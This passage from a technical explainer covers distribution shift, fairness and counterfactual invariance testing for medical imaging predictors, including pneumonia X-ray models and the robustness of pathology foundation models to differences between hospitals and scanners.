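| Annotation | Causal | P(Y \| X) | Trainees draw the outlines instead of senior radiologists | Relabel some or all of the data |
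| Prevalence | Anticausal | P(Y) | The disease is rarer | Reweight the training cases or adjust the probabilities |
| Manifestation | Anticausal | P(B \| Y) | The disease affects the body differently | None without strong assumptions |
| Acquisition | Either | P(X \| B) | Another scanner or protocol | Align and normalise images, or learn features that ignore the scanner |

Prevalence shift is the simplest change to correct. Suppose a predictor was trained where 34.2% of patients had pneumonia, and we use it at a hospital where 10% do. It gives a patient there a probability of 0.62, which is odds of 1.63. The odds of pneumonia before seeing the image are 0.52 at the old prevalence and 0.11 at the new one, so we multiply 1.63 by 0.11/0.52 and get odds of about 0.35, or a probability of 0.26. This calculation assumes that the original probabilities were accurate and that pneumonia looks the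 same in both places. If a different scanner also changes the images, the corrected probability will be inaccurate.

Selecting cases for a dataset can have effects similar to these shifts. Selecting by anatomy acts much like a population shift, discarding blurred images resembles an acquisition shift, and selecting by diagnosis resembles a prevalence shift. Developers who balance sick and healthy cases for training therefore cause a prevalence shift, often without thinking of it as one. Selecting by both image and diagnosis creates a new association between them, and correcting it requires knowing how the curator selected the cases.

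### Differences between groups that look the same in the data

Each of the five shifts is a difference between two datasets. Jones and colleagues instead compare groups of patients within one dataset, such as men and women, and describe three ways bias can arise. The group may affect how common the disease is, how the disease looks, or how people label it. For each, they give one example of a difference that a predictor should use and one that it should not.

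| Mechanism | What differs between groups | Worth using | Worth removing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | P(disease \| group) | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people | Unequal access to skin clinics distorts how common a disease appears in each racial group |
| Presentation | P(visible signs \| disease, group) | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because breast density differs | Some regions refer patients for ultrasound later, when the disease is more advanced |
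| Annotation | P(label \| disease, group) | Doctors take age into account when diagnosing osteoporosis | Labelling software handles reports in one language worse than in another |

The data alone are not enough to distinguish the two examples in the same row. Different mechanisms can also produce similar data. Suppose that 10% of men and 6% of women in a dataset have a pneumonia label. Women at this hospital may really get less pneumonia, or 10% of both may have it and the labellers missed four in ten of the women's cases. Either way, a woman is less likely to have a positive label than a man whose X-ray looks equally hazy. In the first case, the predictor should use the difference, and removing it would produce false alarms in women. In the second, using the difference would make the predictor repeat the labellers' mistakes, and the remedy is to label the images again. A panel that rereads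 a sample of images and blood tests without knowing the patient's sex could probably determine which explanation is true.

Jones and colleagues suggest asking whether the difference should persist where the predictor will be used, whether a known biological mechanism explains it, and whether a medical ethicist would consider it appropriate to use. The first question is the most useful for listing changes because it turns a question of fairness into one about distribution shift.

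Biased labels do more damage when the predictor can easily tell the groups apart. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, trained classifiers to predict age, sex, race or skin type from medical images. The AUC for sex was 0.642 from photographs of the retina and 0.986 from one set of chest X-rays. They then relabelled 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy and trained disease classifiers on the altered labels. Where the AUC for predicting the group was below 0.9, they found no statistically significant loss of accuracy, apparently because the classifier applied what it had learned from the correctly labelled group to everyone. Accuracy for the mislabelled group fell more as the groups became easier to separate. Every attribute they tested on chest X-rays had an AUC above 0.9, so pneumonia predictors that use these images are in the range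 where labelling errors in one group do the most damage.

### The case against ignoring age and sex

Predictors trained only on disease labels often learn features that reveal a patient's demographics. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) found that the features of RAD-DINO, a general-purpose chest X-ray model, could be used to predict sex with an AUC of 1.00, age with 0.90 and race with 0.78. Many researchers see this as a risk and have tried to train predictors whose features lack this information. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) argue in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* that this aim is mistaken.

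They start with breast cancer, which is much more common in women than in men. If a predictor's features have the same distribution in both sexes, its predictions do too, so it flags the same share of men as of women. Fairness researchers call this demographic parity. It puts a lower bound on the predictor's error rates when prevalence differs between groups. Suppose the prevalence is π₀ in one group and π₁ in the other, and the predictor flags a share q of each. Its error rate in each group is at least the difference between q and the prevalence there, so the two error rates add up to at least |π₀ − π₁|. In the pneumonia data, the prevalences at the two hospitals are 34.2% and 1.2%, so a predictor that flagged the same share of patients at both would have error rates adding up to at least 33 percentage points.

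A weaker requirement is that the features have the same distribution in both groups among sick patients, and likewise among healthy patients. This doesn't force the predictor to make errors when prevalence differs between the groups. But one label can cover both mild and severe disease, and if one group has more severe cases, the requirement forces the predictor to represent different conditions in the same way. It also generally prevents the predicted probabilities from being accurate within each group.

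Parikh, Petersen and colleagues replaced the 2023 paper with *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026), which has new proofs and experiments on five tables of personal data and two chest X-ray tasks. They removed half the positive cases from the group with the lower prevalence (for the X-rays, from women), then compared ordinary training with both kinds of invariance. The error gap below is the difference in error rates between groups, among people with the same true label.

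| Task | Measure | Ordinary training | Same features overall | Same features within each label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (table) | AUC | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| | Error gap | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Dutch (table) | AUC | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| | Error gap | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Edema (X-ray) | AUC | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| | Error gap | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The results for the tables strongly support the argument. The X-ray results are milder, as even the stricter requirement halved the error gap while lowering AUC by only 0.01. One reason may be that the method did not fully remove information about sex, since a separate classifier could still identify it from the features with an AUC of about 0.6. However, the difference between men and women in how far the average predicted probability was from the true rate rose from 0.01 to 0.10, and the difference in how often an alarm was correct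 rose from 0.08 to 0.16, so a doctor would have to read the same score differently for a man and a woman.

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) make a more general argument in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*. If, in the training data, group information doesn't improve prediction beyond what the disease features allow, then ordinary training gains nothing by using it in the ideal case of unlimited data, so there is nothing to remove. If it does improve prediction, removing it lowers performance on data that resemble the training data. Removing it can therefore help only if its link to the label weakens or disappears in use. This applies to scanners as much as to sex, and it is the reason for asking whether a link varies between sites.

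Petersen and colleagues raise another difficulty with counterfactual invariance to sex. It is fairly clear what it means to image the same chest with another scanner, but much less clear what the same patient would look like with a different sex. Torso shape, organ size, body fat, habits and the course of the disease might all change, and somebody has to decide which of these changes the prediction should ignore. They also note that tissue can obscure a recording more in some patients than in others. A predictor should be less confident about an obscured recording, so "same prediction" would be the wrong entry even if the disease were identical.

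### Supplying the variable as an input

If a variable changes the risk of disease, the predictor can receive it along with the image. Blaas, Goliński and colleagues (2024), in *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare*, explain why this can work better than ignoring it. Suppose that Z, say age, influences both the disease and the image, and that the new hospital differs only in its mix of ages. By Bayes' rule,

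P(Y | X, Z) is proportional to P(X | Y, Z) × P(Y | Z)

Neither factor on the right depends on how many patients of each age there are, so the correct prediction for a given image and age is the same in both hospitals. Without Z, the predictor has to average over the patient's possible ages, using weights that reflect the training hospital's patients. If the mix of ages changes, those weights are wrong.

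Their simulations have a single measurement X, a disease Y and a variable Z with two values. In the first simulation, the relationship between X and Y reverses depending on Z. Sick patients have an average X of 1 and healthy patients −1 when Z = 0, but sick patients average −3 and healthy patients 3 when Z = 1. In the training data, 40% of patients have Z = 1. A predictor with access to Z kept the best achievable performance however much that share changed. A predictor without Z did worse than guessing once the share passed 80%, and one trained to be invariant to Z also fell short of the best.

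The second simulation has the same causal structure as the first, but sick patients have higher values of X than healthy ones in both groups. All the predictors did about equally well. In the third, Z has no influence on Y. The two are linked only through a common cause, and the strength of that link changes. Giving the predictor Z did not protect it from this change, and sometimes made it less robust than leaving Z out. A predictor trained to ignore Z was slightly more robust than one that was not given it.

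The effect was small on real data. Blaas and colleagues used 21,837 heart recordings (ECGs) from 18,885 patients and built test sets in which the share of patients over 74 rose from 25% to 90%. Giving the predictor each patient's age helped slightly for some diagnoses, including heart attack, but not consistently for the others, and it did not lower the AUC. They considered whether the recording already reveals the patient's age, but a predictor trained to estimate age from it explained only 64% of the variation. The simulations show that ignoring a real risk factor can make predictions much worse, while the ECG test suggests that the loss is sometimes negligible. Including a variable that affects the disease, such as age, seems a sensible default, provided that the risk at each age is about the same in both places.

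### When ignoring the variable is still the better choice

Supplying Z requires knowing it when the predictor is used, and hospitals do not always record it or pass it on. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes a predictor of how severely Alzheimer's disease affects daily life. It receives biomarkers and the volumes of brain regions but no demographic information, which is withheld for privacy, so it must cope with changes in the mix of patients without that information. It is not always best for a predictor to use every variable whose own causal mechanism stays the same everywhere. Liu and colleagues construct a case where one such variable depends on both the label and an unstable variable, and using it increases the worst-case error.

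If a risk factor is missing from the data but visible in the image, as age is in a chest X-ray, the analyst can train the predictor as usual and let it use that visual information. Petersen and colleagues see a possible advantage in this, because the predictor might pick up the physical differences that matter for the disease, on a continuous scale, instead of relying on recorded categories that fit some patients badly. They call this view idealised, and the predictor may equally learn a shortcut.

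Removing group information can also help when its link to the label is unstable. Jones and Glocker trained classifiers on data containing one of the three biases and tested them on data without it. When the groups were easy to tell apart, methods that remove group information raised accuracy for the disadvantaged group and kept it about the same for the other. When the groups were hard to tell apart, the same methods substantially lowered accuracy for both. These results fit the theoretical argument, since the bias was present in training and absent in the test. They also explain some of the conflicting results in earlier work. The case for invariance is therefore stronger for chest X-rays than for photographs of the retina.

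Much of the disagreement is about requiring features to have the same distribution in every group overall. For an anticausal task like diagnosis, counterfactual invariance implies only a milder condition, that features have the same distribution across groups among patients with the same label. The objection about prevalence does not apply to this condition, but the objections about severity and accurate probabilities still do. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) finds that meeting such a statistical condition gives little assurance that a predictor is counterfactually invariant.

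Parikh and colleagues accept some uses of invariance. Ordinary training made the features reveal more about the group than the task required, and removing some of that excess does little harm to performance. They suggest a weaker penalty instead of a strict ban on that information, and note that invariance may be useful when a new hospital has images but no labels. These concessions bring the two sides fairly close. Neither side argues that a predictor should use the style of a side marker, and the advocates of invariance have no good answer to the example of breast cancer, whose rate differs between men and women.

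### Choosing an action

The pneumonia predictor should ignore scanner, side markers, image processing and tilt. They affect the image but not the lungs, and their links to pneumonia depend on local practice. View position is similar, but ignoring it discards a clue, because patients X-rayed at the bedside are sicker on average. The clue is probably not worth keeping, since hospitals differ in when they use the bedside machine.

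The predictor should ignore tubes and drains too, for the sake of untreated patients, even where their link to the label is stable.

Age changes the risk of pneumonia and hospitals usually record it, so it should be an input. Sex should be an input too if, in the local data, men and women of the same age have clearly different risks and the difference does not come from who gets an X-ray. Otherwise the predictor should ignore sex, and the analyst should check the error rates for each sex but not try to remove every trace of it from the features.

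One kind of entry fits none of the four actions below. If doctors' referral habits mean that hospitals see patients at different stages of a disease, the disease itself looks different at each hospital. In *No Fair Lunch*, Jones and colleagues say they know of no general remedy except collecting better data.

| Type of entry | Action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Affects the image but not the disease, and is linked to the label through confounding or selection | Ignore | Scanner, view position, side markers, image processing |
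| Follows from the diagnosis or treatment | Ignore | Tubes and drains |
| Changes the risk of disease by about the same amount everywhere, and is known in use | Use as input | Age |
| Changes how the disease looks, for biological reasons | Use as input | Sex, for breast cancer |
| Changes the risk of disease but is not known in use | Correct for prevalence, and leave its traces in the image alone | Age, where the hospital withholds it |
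| Linked to the label in a way that varies between sites, for reasons other than biology | Ignore | Race, where access to clinics is unequal |
| Changes only how common the disease is | Correct for prevalence | 34.2% at one hospital and 1.2% at another |
| Changes what the labellers count as disease | Relabel | Software at one site, a panel of radiologists at another |

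## Testing whether a model ignores them

A direct test of whether the pneumonia predictor ignores something, such as the scanner, needs two versions of the same case that differ only in that respect. A hospital normally has just one, so testers can create the other by editing the input, scanning the same patient or specimen again on other equipment, or generating it with a model. They can also check whether the predictor's outputs on ordinary data show the statistical patterns that an invariant predictor would have to produce.

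### Flip rate and prediction variance

Editing, rescanning and generating all give several versions of each case, so the same two measures, defined in *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues, 2026), apply to all three methods. f(xᵢ) is the predicted probability for patient i, and f(xᵢ(z)) is the prediction on the version of the image with Z set to z. The predictor raises an alarm when the predicted probability is above some threshold.

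- The flip rate is the share of versions on which the decision (alarm or no alarm) differs from the decision on the original image, averaged over patients.
- The prediction variance is the variance of f(xᵢ(z)) across one patient's versions, averaged over patients.

Here are two made-up patients, each with an original image from scanner A and a threshold of 0.5.

| | Scanner A | Scanner B | Scanner C | Scanner D | Flips | Variance |
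|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 1 of 4 | 0.0029 |
| Patient 2 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0 of 4 | 0.0200 |

The flip rate is 12.5%, and all of it comes from patient 1, although patient 2's predictions vary far more. Raising the threshold to 0.6 would increase the flip rate to 50% without changing the predictor. A tester should therefore report both measures and use the threshold the hospital will use.

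Neither measure requires a diagnosis, so a hospital can compute both on unlabelled images. The tester has to choose a weight for each value of Z. Equal weights are simple, but a hospital that takes 90% of its images on one scanner may prefer weights that reflect this.

### Editing the input directly

The easiest test is to edit the input directly. The tester inverts the colours, covers the side marker, rotates the image or swaps a word, then runs the predictor again. This works when the tester can write the change as a rule and is confident that the rule doesn't change the signs of disease.

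In *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, Ebbert and Della Corte (2025) applied such edits to patches of prostate tissue from nine biopsies. They shifted brightness and contrast by up to 20%, removed colour, added noise, rotated and flipped the patches, and altered the strength of the dyes. The task was to classify the tissue's growth pattern using features from seven pretrained models. Applying all the edits at once lowered accuracy on unseen slides for every model except UNI2, whose accuracy rose.

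Accuracy can hide changes in a model's answers. A classifier can be right about 60 patches out of 100 both before and after an edit and still have changed its answer on dozens of them. Flip rate, the share of answers that change, would show this. The strength of the edits matters too, since a failure on images that no laboratory would produce is weak evidence of how the model will perform in use. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* (Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for haematoxylin and eosin, the purple and pink dyes that pathologists use to make tissue visible. It selects reference staining conditions and then simulates variation towards known, measurable targets. A tester of X-rays could do something similar by measuring the contrast of images from several hospitals and editing only within that range.

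An edit tests only whether a predictor ignores the features that were edited. Scanners differ in their optics, resolution, compression and software, so passing a contrast test does not show that a predictor is invariant to the scanner, as the list requires.

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compares the treatment decisions of medical language models and clinicians on versions of written clinical cases that differ in the patient's gender, the language style and the format. When the clinical content stayed the same, the models changed their recommendations in response to gender and style more than the clinicians did. The style changes imitated ways of writing associated with underrepresented groups of patients and with lower quality of care.

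The clinicians' answers show how much variation to expect from people, which helps the tester set a tolerance. The format changes are harder to interpret. To make them, the researchers had two AI agents turn each description into a conversation between doctor and patient, and a language model summarise the conversation. Either step may hide or play down clinical information, in which case a different recommendation could be justified. Before counting a changed answer as a failure, the tester should have a clinician confirm that the two versions describe the same case.

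Word swaps can also be incomplete. Veitch and colleagues tested predictors on clothing reviews by replacing positive adjectives with negative ones and the reverse. Sentiment also affects a review's length and detail, which the swap leaves unchanged, so the swap tests only part of sentiment's effect on the text. In another experiment, they avoided this problem by writing Z into the text themselves. They tossed a coin for each review and, depending on the result, replaced common words such as "the" with a marked version such as "thexxxxx". Because they had made the change, they could undo it exactly.

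### Scanning the same specimen again

A slide of tissue does not change between scans, so pathologists can scan it on a second machine to get a real pair of images. *SCORPION* (2025) provides 480 tissue regions, each imaged on five scanners, for a total of 2,400 aligned patches. PLISM, a larger public dataset, covers 46 types of human tissue under 91 combinations of 13 staining protocols and seven scanners. For each stain, all the scanners imaged the same physical section. But a section can only be stained once, so comparisons between stains use neighbouring slices, which have the same structure but not exactly the same cells.

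*Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025) reports a test of three models on slides scanned on three machines. The researchers measured how well the cancer grades a model gave the same slide agreed across scanners, using quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The models averaged 0.956, 0.929 and 0.905 across pairs of scanners. Most slides got the same grade on every scanner, and most of the rest moved by one step. A one-step change may still matter, because a move between the lowest grade and the next can decide whether a patient gets treatment or only monitoring.

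Other results look less consistent. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) reports scanner bias in large pretrained models that were tested on predicting a gene mutation in lung cancer. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* (2026), a study of soft tissue tumours, found encouraging robustness in several of the seven models tested, especially when the training data included a few slides with varied staining.

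Part of the difference probably comes from what each study measured. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) cites evidence that rescanning slides hardly changes the AUC but shifts the predicted probabilities, so a fixed threshold catches a different share of cases. The network that missed almost every edema case at Stanford failed in a similar way. A test on repeated scans should therefore compare probabilities and decisions as well as AUC.

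Rescanning is much less practical for patients, because a second chest X-ray means more radiation and the patient will have breathed and moved in between. A hospital that keeps the raw detector data can still get exact pairs for changes that happen after the exposure. It can process the same exposure with the old and new versions of the software and compare the model's predictions.

### Generating the missing image

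For a chest X-ray from the other scanner, the tester may have to rely on a counterfactual image. A careful way to produce one is a deep structural causal model. It starts from a causal graph and writes each variable as a function of its direct causes and a hidden noise term:

vᵢ = fᵢ(causes of vᵢ, uᵢ)

The noise uᵢ stands for everything outside the graph that affects vᵢ. "Deep" means that neural networks learn the functions from data. To change the scanner for a particular patient, the model takes three steps, which causal researchers call abduction, action and prediction.

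1. Infer the hidden variables. An encoder network turns the patient's image and recorded attributes into a list of numbers that represents what the graph leaves out, such as the shape of the ribs and the tilt of the shoulders.
2. Change the attribute. The model sets the scanner to B and removes the influence of anything that normally determines which scanner a patient gets.
3. Regenerate the image. The model recomputes whatever depends on the scanner, keeps the hidden numbers as they were, and decodes everything into a new image.

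A one-number example shows why the first step matters. Suppose the average brightness of an X-ray is 100 + 20Z + u, where Z is 0 for scanner A and 1 for scanner B. If a patient's image from scanner A has a brightness of 107, then u = 7. Setting Z to 1 and keeping u gives 127, the brightness the same patient's image would have had on scanner B. A typical image from scanner B would have a brightness of 120, but it would show a different patient's chest.

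The result depends on the graph being right and on there being no unrecorded common causes, and the images cannot confirm either. Suppose sicker patients get the portable machine and nobody recorded how sick they were. The generator would learn that portable machines produce hazier lungs, so it would add haze when switching a healthy patient's image to the portable machine. A good pneumonia predictor would raise its score in response, and the tester would wrongly record a failure. The training data must also include similar patients on both scanners, or the generator has to extrapolate.

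#### What else changes when one attribute changes

Researchers use "counterfactual" for images they make in quite different ways. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas, 2026) compares three ways of conditioning a generator, which differ in what happens to the other recorded variables when one changes.

| Conditioning | What happens to the other variables |
|---|---|
| Deterministic | They all keep their values |
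| Undirected | Anything associated with the changed variable changes too |
| Causal | Only the effects of the changed variable change |

They first used coloured images of handwritten digits, where they had set the causal relationships themselves and so knew the right answer. Causal conditioning was the best method, or not significantly worse than the best, in every case. Deterministic conditioning left effects unchanged when they should have changed, and undirected conditioning altered causes that should have stayed the same.

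They then trained the generators on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford. They assumed that age influences the risk of pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), and that both affect lung volume. When they changed a patient's lung volume, the apparent age in the new image moved by an average of 10.6 years with undirected conditioning, 3.7 with deterministic conditioning and 3.8 with causal conditioning.

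Undirected conditioning is the wrong choice for a stress test because it also changes variables correlated with the attribute. In data where portable scanners are associated with pneumonia, switching to a portable scanner would also tend to add pneumonia. Deterministic and causal conditioning are equivalent for the scanner, because it affects only the image. They can differ for age or sex, which may affect other recorded variables.

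When the researchers altered only the lung volume, even causal conditioning wrongly changed whether the patient had an effusion in about 31% of the images. When they reversed the arrows in one of the digit graphs, causal conditioning did as badly as the worse of the other two methods on every comparison.

Two controls help separate the predictor's faults from the generator's. In the first, the tester regenerates each image with its own recorded attributes, so nothing should change, and measures the flip rate. Any flips come from the generator's imperfect reconstruction. In the second, a radiologist who doesn't know which image is real looks at a sample of pairs and says whether the disease looks the same.

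### Sixteen versions of each patient

Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues tested whether counterfactual images can reveal a bias that they had put there on purpose. They trained classifiers to detect pleural effusion and generated 16 versions of each test image, covering two sexes and eight ages from 20 to 90, with disease and the other recorded variables held fixed. They then made three families of biased classifiers, each at three increasing strengths:

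- For the first family, they added 0.5, 1 or 2 to the log-odds of disease for women. This leaves the ranking of patients within each sex untouched, so the AUC for men and for women stays the same.
- For the second, they removed most of the sick men and healthy women from the training data.
- For the third, they removed training cases so that effusion went with old age more strongly than it really does.

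This gives three steps of increasing bias in each family, starting from the ordinary classifier, or nine steps in all. A good measure should rise at every step. The table shows the number of steps at which each measure rose, averaged over three repetitions. "Loss" is the cross-entropy, which penalises confident wrong predictions most.

| Measure | Trained and tested on CheXpert | Trained and tested on MIMIC | Trained on CheXpert, tested on MIMIC |
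|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss on the real images | 6.33 | 7.00 | 6.66 |
| Loss of the prediction averaged over the 16 versions | 8.33 | 8.33 | 8.00 |
| Average of the 16 losses | 8.66 | 8.00 | 8.33 |
| Average loss on the worst half of the versions | 8.33 | 8.00 | 8.33 |
| Average loss on the worst quarter | 8.00 | 7.66 | 7.66 |
| Average loss on the worst tenth | 8.00 | 7.00 | 7.66 |
| Loss on the single worst version | 7.33 | 7.33 | 7.33 |

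MIMIC is a second large collection of chest X-rays. On CheXpert, the ordinary loss barely reacted to the first family of biases, going from 0.444 to 0.445 and 0.443 before rising to 0.502. The average of the 16 losses rose steadily, from 0.594 to 0.724, 0.771 and 0.919. The counterfactual measures did better than the ordinary loss in almost every comparison, although measures based on a few extreme versions were less reliable. (The 7.33 for the worst version on CheXpert may be an underestimate. For one classifier, the published worst-case loss is lower than the average over the worst tenth, which is impossible.)

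Flip rate and prediction variance also tended to rise with the bias. They correlated strongly with the gap in AUC between the best and worst patient groups. Computing that gap normally requires labels, so the correlation supports using these two measures when a hospital has images but no diagnoses.

The absolute values are harder to use. The classifier trained on CheXpert and tested on MIMIC had a flip rate of 14.3% with no added bias. The strongest sex bias from the training data raised it to 15.8%, the strongest age bias to 17.4%, and adding 2 to the log-odds for women raised it to 24.3%. A hospital testing a purchased predictor has no unbiased copy for comparison, so it could not tell whether a flip rate of 15.8% was normal. Some of the 14.3% presumably comes from the generator and some from real reliance on age and sex. Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues recommend validating the generator and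 using their measures alongside conventional external tests. Whether the measures predict the loss at a real hospital is a separate question.

### Conditions that ordinary data can check

The remaining kind of test needs no second version of any image. It relies on Veitch and colleagues' idea that a counterfactually invariant predictor can use only W, the part of the input that Z does not influence. Whenever the causal graph implies that W and Z are independent, the predictions must be independent of Z too.

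In an anticausal task, the label Y influences W, and confounding or selection links Y to Z. The only connection between W and Z therefore runs through Y. Among patients with the same diagnosis, that connection disappears, so an invariant predictor must satisfy

f(X) ⊥ Z | Y

In a causal task with confounding only, W influences Y, and a common cause U influences both Y and Z. The connection now runs W → Y ← U → Z, with two arrows meeting at Y. Two causes of the same effect need not be associated with each other, so W and Z are independent, and an invariant predictor must satisfy

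f(X) ⊥ Z

Comparing only cases with the same label would be a mistake here. In the product reviews, let W be how clearly the reviewer writes, and suppose again that books attract both generous voters and cheerful reviewers. Among reviews with many votes, a badly written one is more likely to be about a book, and so more likely to be cheerful. Holding the votes fixed therefore creates a link between clarity and sentiment.

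In a causal task with selection only, Y and Z both affect which cases enter the dataset. This links W to Z through Y. Holding Y fixed breaks the link, so the condition is again f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, provided that the association between Y and Z is purely spurious.

The anticausal condition applies to the pneumonia predictor, so the analyst splits the patients by diagnosis and, within each group, compares the predictions for the two scanners. Suppose the wards and the emergency department use different scanners and have pneumonia rates of 41.1% and 32.8%, as at Mount Sinai. On both scanners, a predictor gives patients with pneumonia 0.70 on average and patients without it 0.20. Its overall average is 0.41 on the wards and 0.36 in the emergency department, so it fails f(X) ⊥ Z. That is the wrong test here, and the predictor's averages agree within each diagnosis, as the right test requires. A full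 check compares the whole distribution of predictions, since two groups can have the same average but different distributions.

This test needs only recorded values of Z, reliable labels and enough patients in each group. Finding enough patients can be hard. For example, splitting the 39 pneumonia images from Indiana evenly between two scanners would leave about 20 for each.

### A predictor that passes and still changes every time

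The conditions are necessary for invariance but not sufficient, as Veitch and colleagues acknowledge. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, by Fawkes and Evans, shows how far from invariant a predictor can be while still meeting them. Let Z be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let U be a separate coin flip, and let the output be Z XOR U, which is 1 when Z and U differ and 0 otherwise.

| U | Output if Z = 0 | Output if Z = 1 |
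|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 half the time whatever the value of Z, so it is independent of Z and passes the test. Yet changing Z changes the output in every row, so the flip rate between the two values of Z is 100%.

A predictor could behave this way if it combined two irrelevant features. Suppose technicians place the side marker on the left or the right at random, and the predictor raises an alarm for left markers on scanner A and right markers on scanner B. On each scanner, it raises an alarm for half of the sick patients and half of the healthy ones, and moving any patient to the other scanner reverses the decision.

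Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independence conditions bounds the probability that an output stays the same when Z changes, even for a yes-or-no output. Knowing the alarm rate does give a bound, but not a very useful one. Their analysis of the simplest case implies that if a predictor flags 10% of patients on each scanner, at least 80% would get the same decision on both. The 10% flagged on scanner A could still be entirely different people from the 10% flagged on scanner B.

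The same argument limits what counterfactual images can show. Many causal models fit the same data but imply different counterfactuals, so the image a generator produces depends on its design and assumptions. To find out what happens in a particular case, a tester needs a real pair of scans or an edit whose effect they know exactly.

A predictor that clearly violates a condition cannot be invariant, because an invariant predictor must satisfy it. This holds only if the causal graph is right. For example, if patients on the portable machine have more severe pneumonia, even an invariant predictor may give them higher scores than other patients with pneumonia. Fawkes and Evans's more general version of the condition compares patients who are alike in a set of variables that accounts for all the non-causal association between Z and the prediction. Here, the analyst could compare patients with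 the same diagnosis and severity.

Some evidence also suggests that predictors like the XOR example are uncommon. Veitch and colleagues trained text predictors with a penalty for violating the right condition, and when the researchers swapped words, the outputs of predictors that came closer to satisfying the condition changed less. This is reassuring for predictors trained in the usual way on similar data, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular one will behave the same way.

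Fawkes and Evans also show that strict invariance may be too strong a requirement. In almost all causal models with discrete variables, an invariant predictor can use only inputs that Z does not affect. If the scanner affects every pixel, that leaves only predictors that give everyone the same answer. An exception would be if one scanner made every pixel brighter by the same amount, because a predictor that used only the differences between pixels would then be invariant. Real scanners rarely differ in such a simple way, which is a good reason to give each entry on the list a tolerance.

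### Hospital signatures in pathology models

Researchers have studied pathology foundation models in particular detail. These are large networks, pretrained on up to millions of tissue slides, that turn a small patch of tissue into a list of numbers called features. Other developers build diagnostic predictors on these features. If the features mainly reflect which hospital prepared the slide, every predictor built on them may also depend on the hospital.

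de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten of these models with 2,000 patches, covering five cancer types from five centres. Simple classifiers trained on the features of the model Phikon-v2 identified the centre correctly 99.3% of the time and the cancer type 83.0% of the time. When a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a patch by the most similar patches, got the cancer type wrong with Phikon-v2, the closest patches responsible came from the same centre in more than 95% of cases. Chance would give 20%.

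To compare models, de Jong and colleagues introduced the robustness index. For each patch, they took the 50 patches with the most similar features and counted how many showed the same cancer type and how many came from the same centre. The index is the first count divided by the second, each summed over all patches. A value above 1 means cancer type shapes the features more than the centre does. Values ranged from 0.74 for Phikon-v2 to 1.2 for Virchow2, the only model above 1.

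In June 2026, researchers at BIFOLD, an AI institute in Berlin, the company Aignostics and other institutions published PathoROB, a public benchmark with around 100,000 patches, 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. It uses a revised index that ignores neighbours sharing both the class and the centre, because their similarity could come from either:

robustness index = SO / (SO + OS)

SO counts neighbours of the same class from another centre, and OS counts neighbours of another class from the same centre. Suppose a tumour patch from hospital A has 11 nearest neighbours: six tumour patches from A, three tumour patches from B and two normal patches from A. The revised index would be 3 / (3 + 2) = 0.6. The original index would be 9/8, or about 1.1, because nine neighbours share the patch's class and eight share its hospital. The revised index runs from 0 to 1, so its values are not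 comparable with those of the original.

All 20 models in PathoROB showed some lack of robustness, with robustness scores from 0.463 to 0.877. The researchers could identify the hospital from the models' features with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one case, a predictor confidently classified a clearly malignant patch as normal because it had learned to associate the patch's hospital with healthy tissue.

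Newer models and methods have raised the scores. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) trained ten existing models further to make them less sensitive to staining and scanners, which raised the average index from 0.72 to 0.87. Four of the ten also appear in the 2025 study.

| Model | Original index (2025) | Revised index | Revised index after fine-tuning |
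|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.84 | 0.476 | 0.630 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 0.469 | 0.806 |
| UNI2-h | 0.93 | 0.757 | 0.908 |
| Virchow2 | 1.2 | 0.858 | 0.918 |

*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (November 2026) reports that training seven models on PLISM's matched scans raised their PathoROB scores from 0.470–0.861 to 0.836–0.909. These scores are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers also used PathoROB to decide when to stop training. The models' classifications mostly improved, but the probabilities of several models became less accurate.

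An average index can hide weak spots. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, found that on Camelyon, the part of PathoROB with breast cancer metastases in lymph nodes, only 10% to 46% of patches counted towards the index, depending on the model. The others had no neighbour of either informative kind among their 11 nearest. Grisi and colleagues propose a score for every patch, which they call CRoMa:

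CRoMa = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO)

Here d_SO is the average distance to the five nearest patches of the same class from other centres, and d_OS is the average distance to the five nearest patches of another class from the same centre. A negative score means the centre matters more than the tissue for that patch. Virchow2 and CONCH were the best models by this measure on Camelyon. Virchow2 scored zero or below for 12.9% of patches, compared with 99.3% for Hibou-L.

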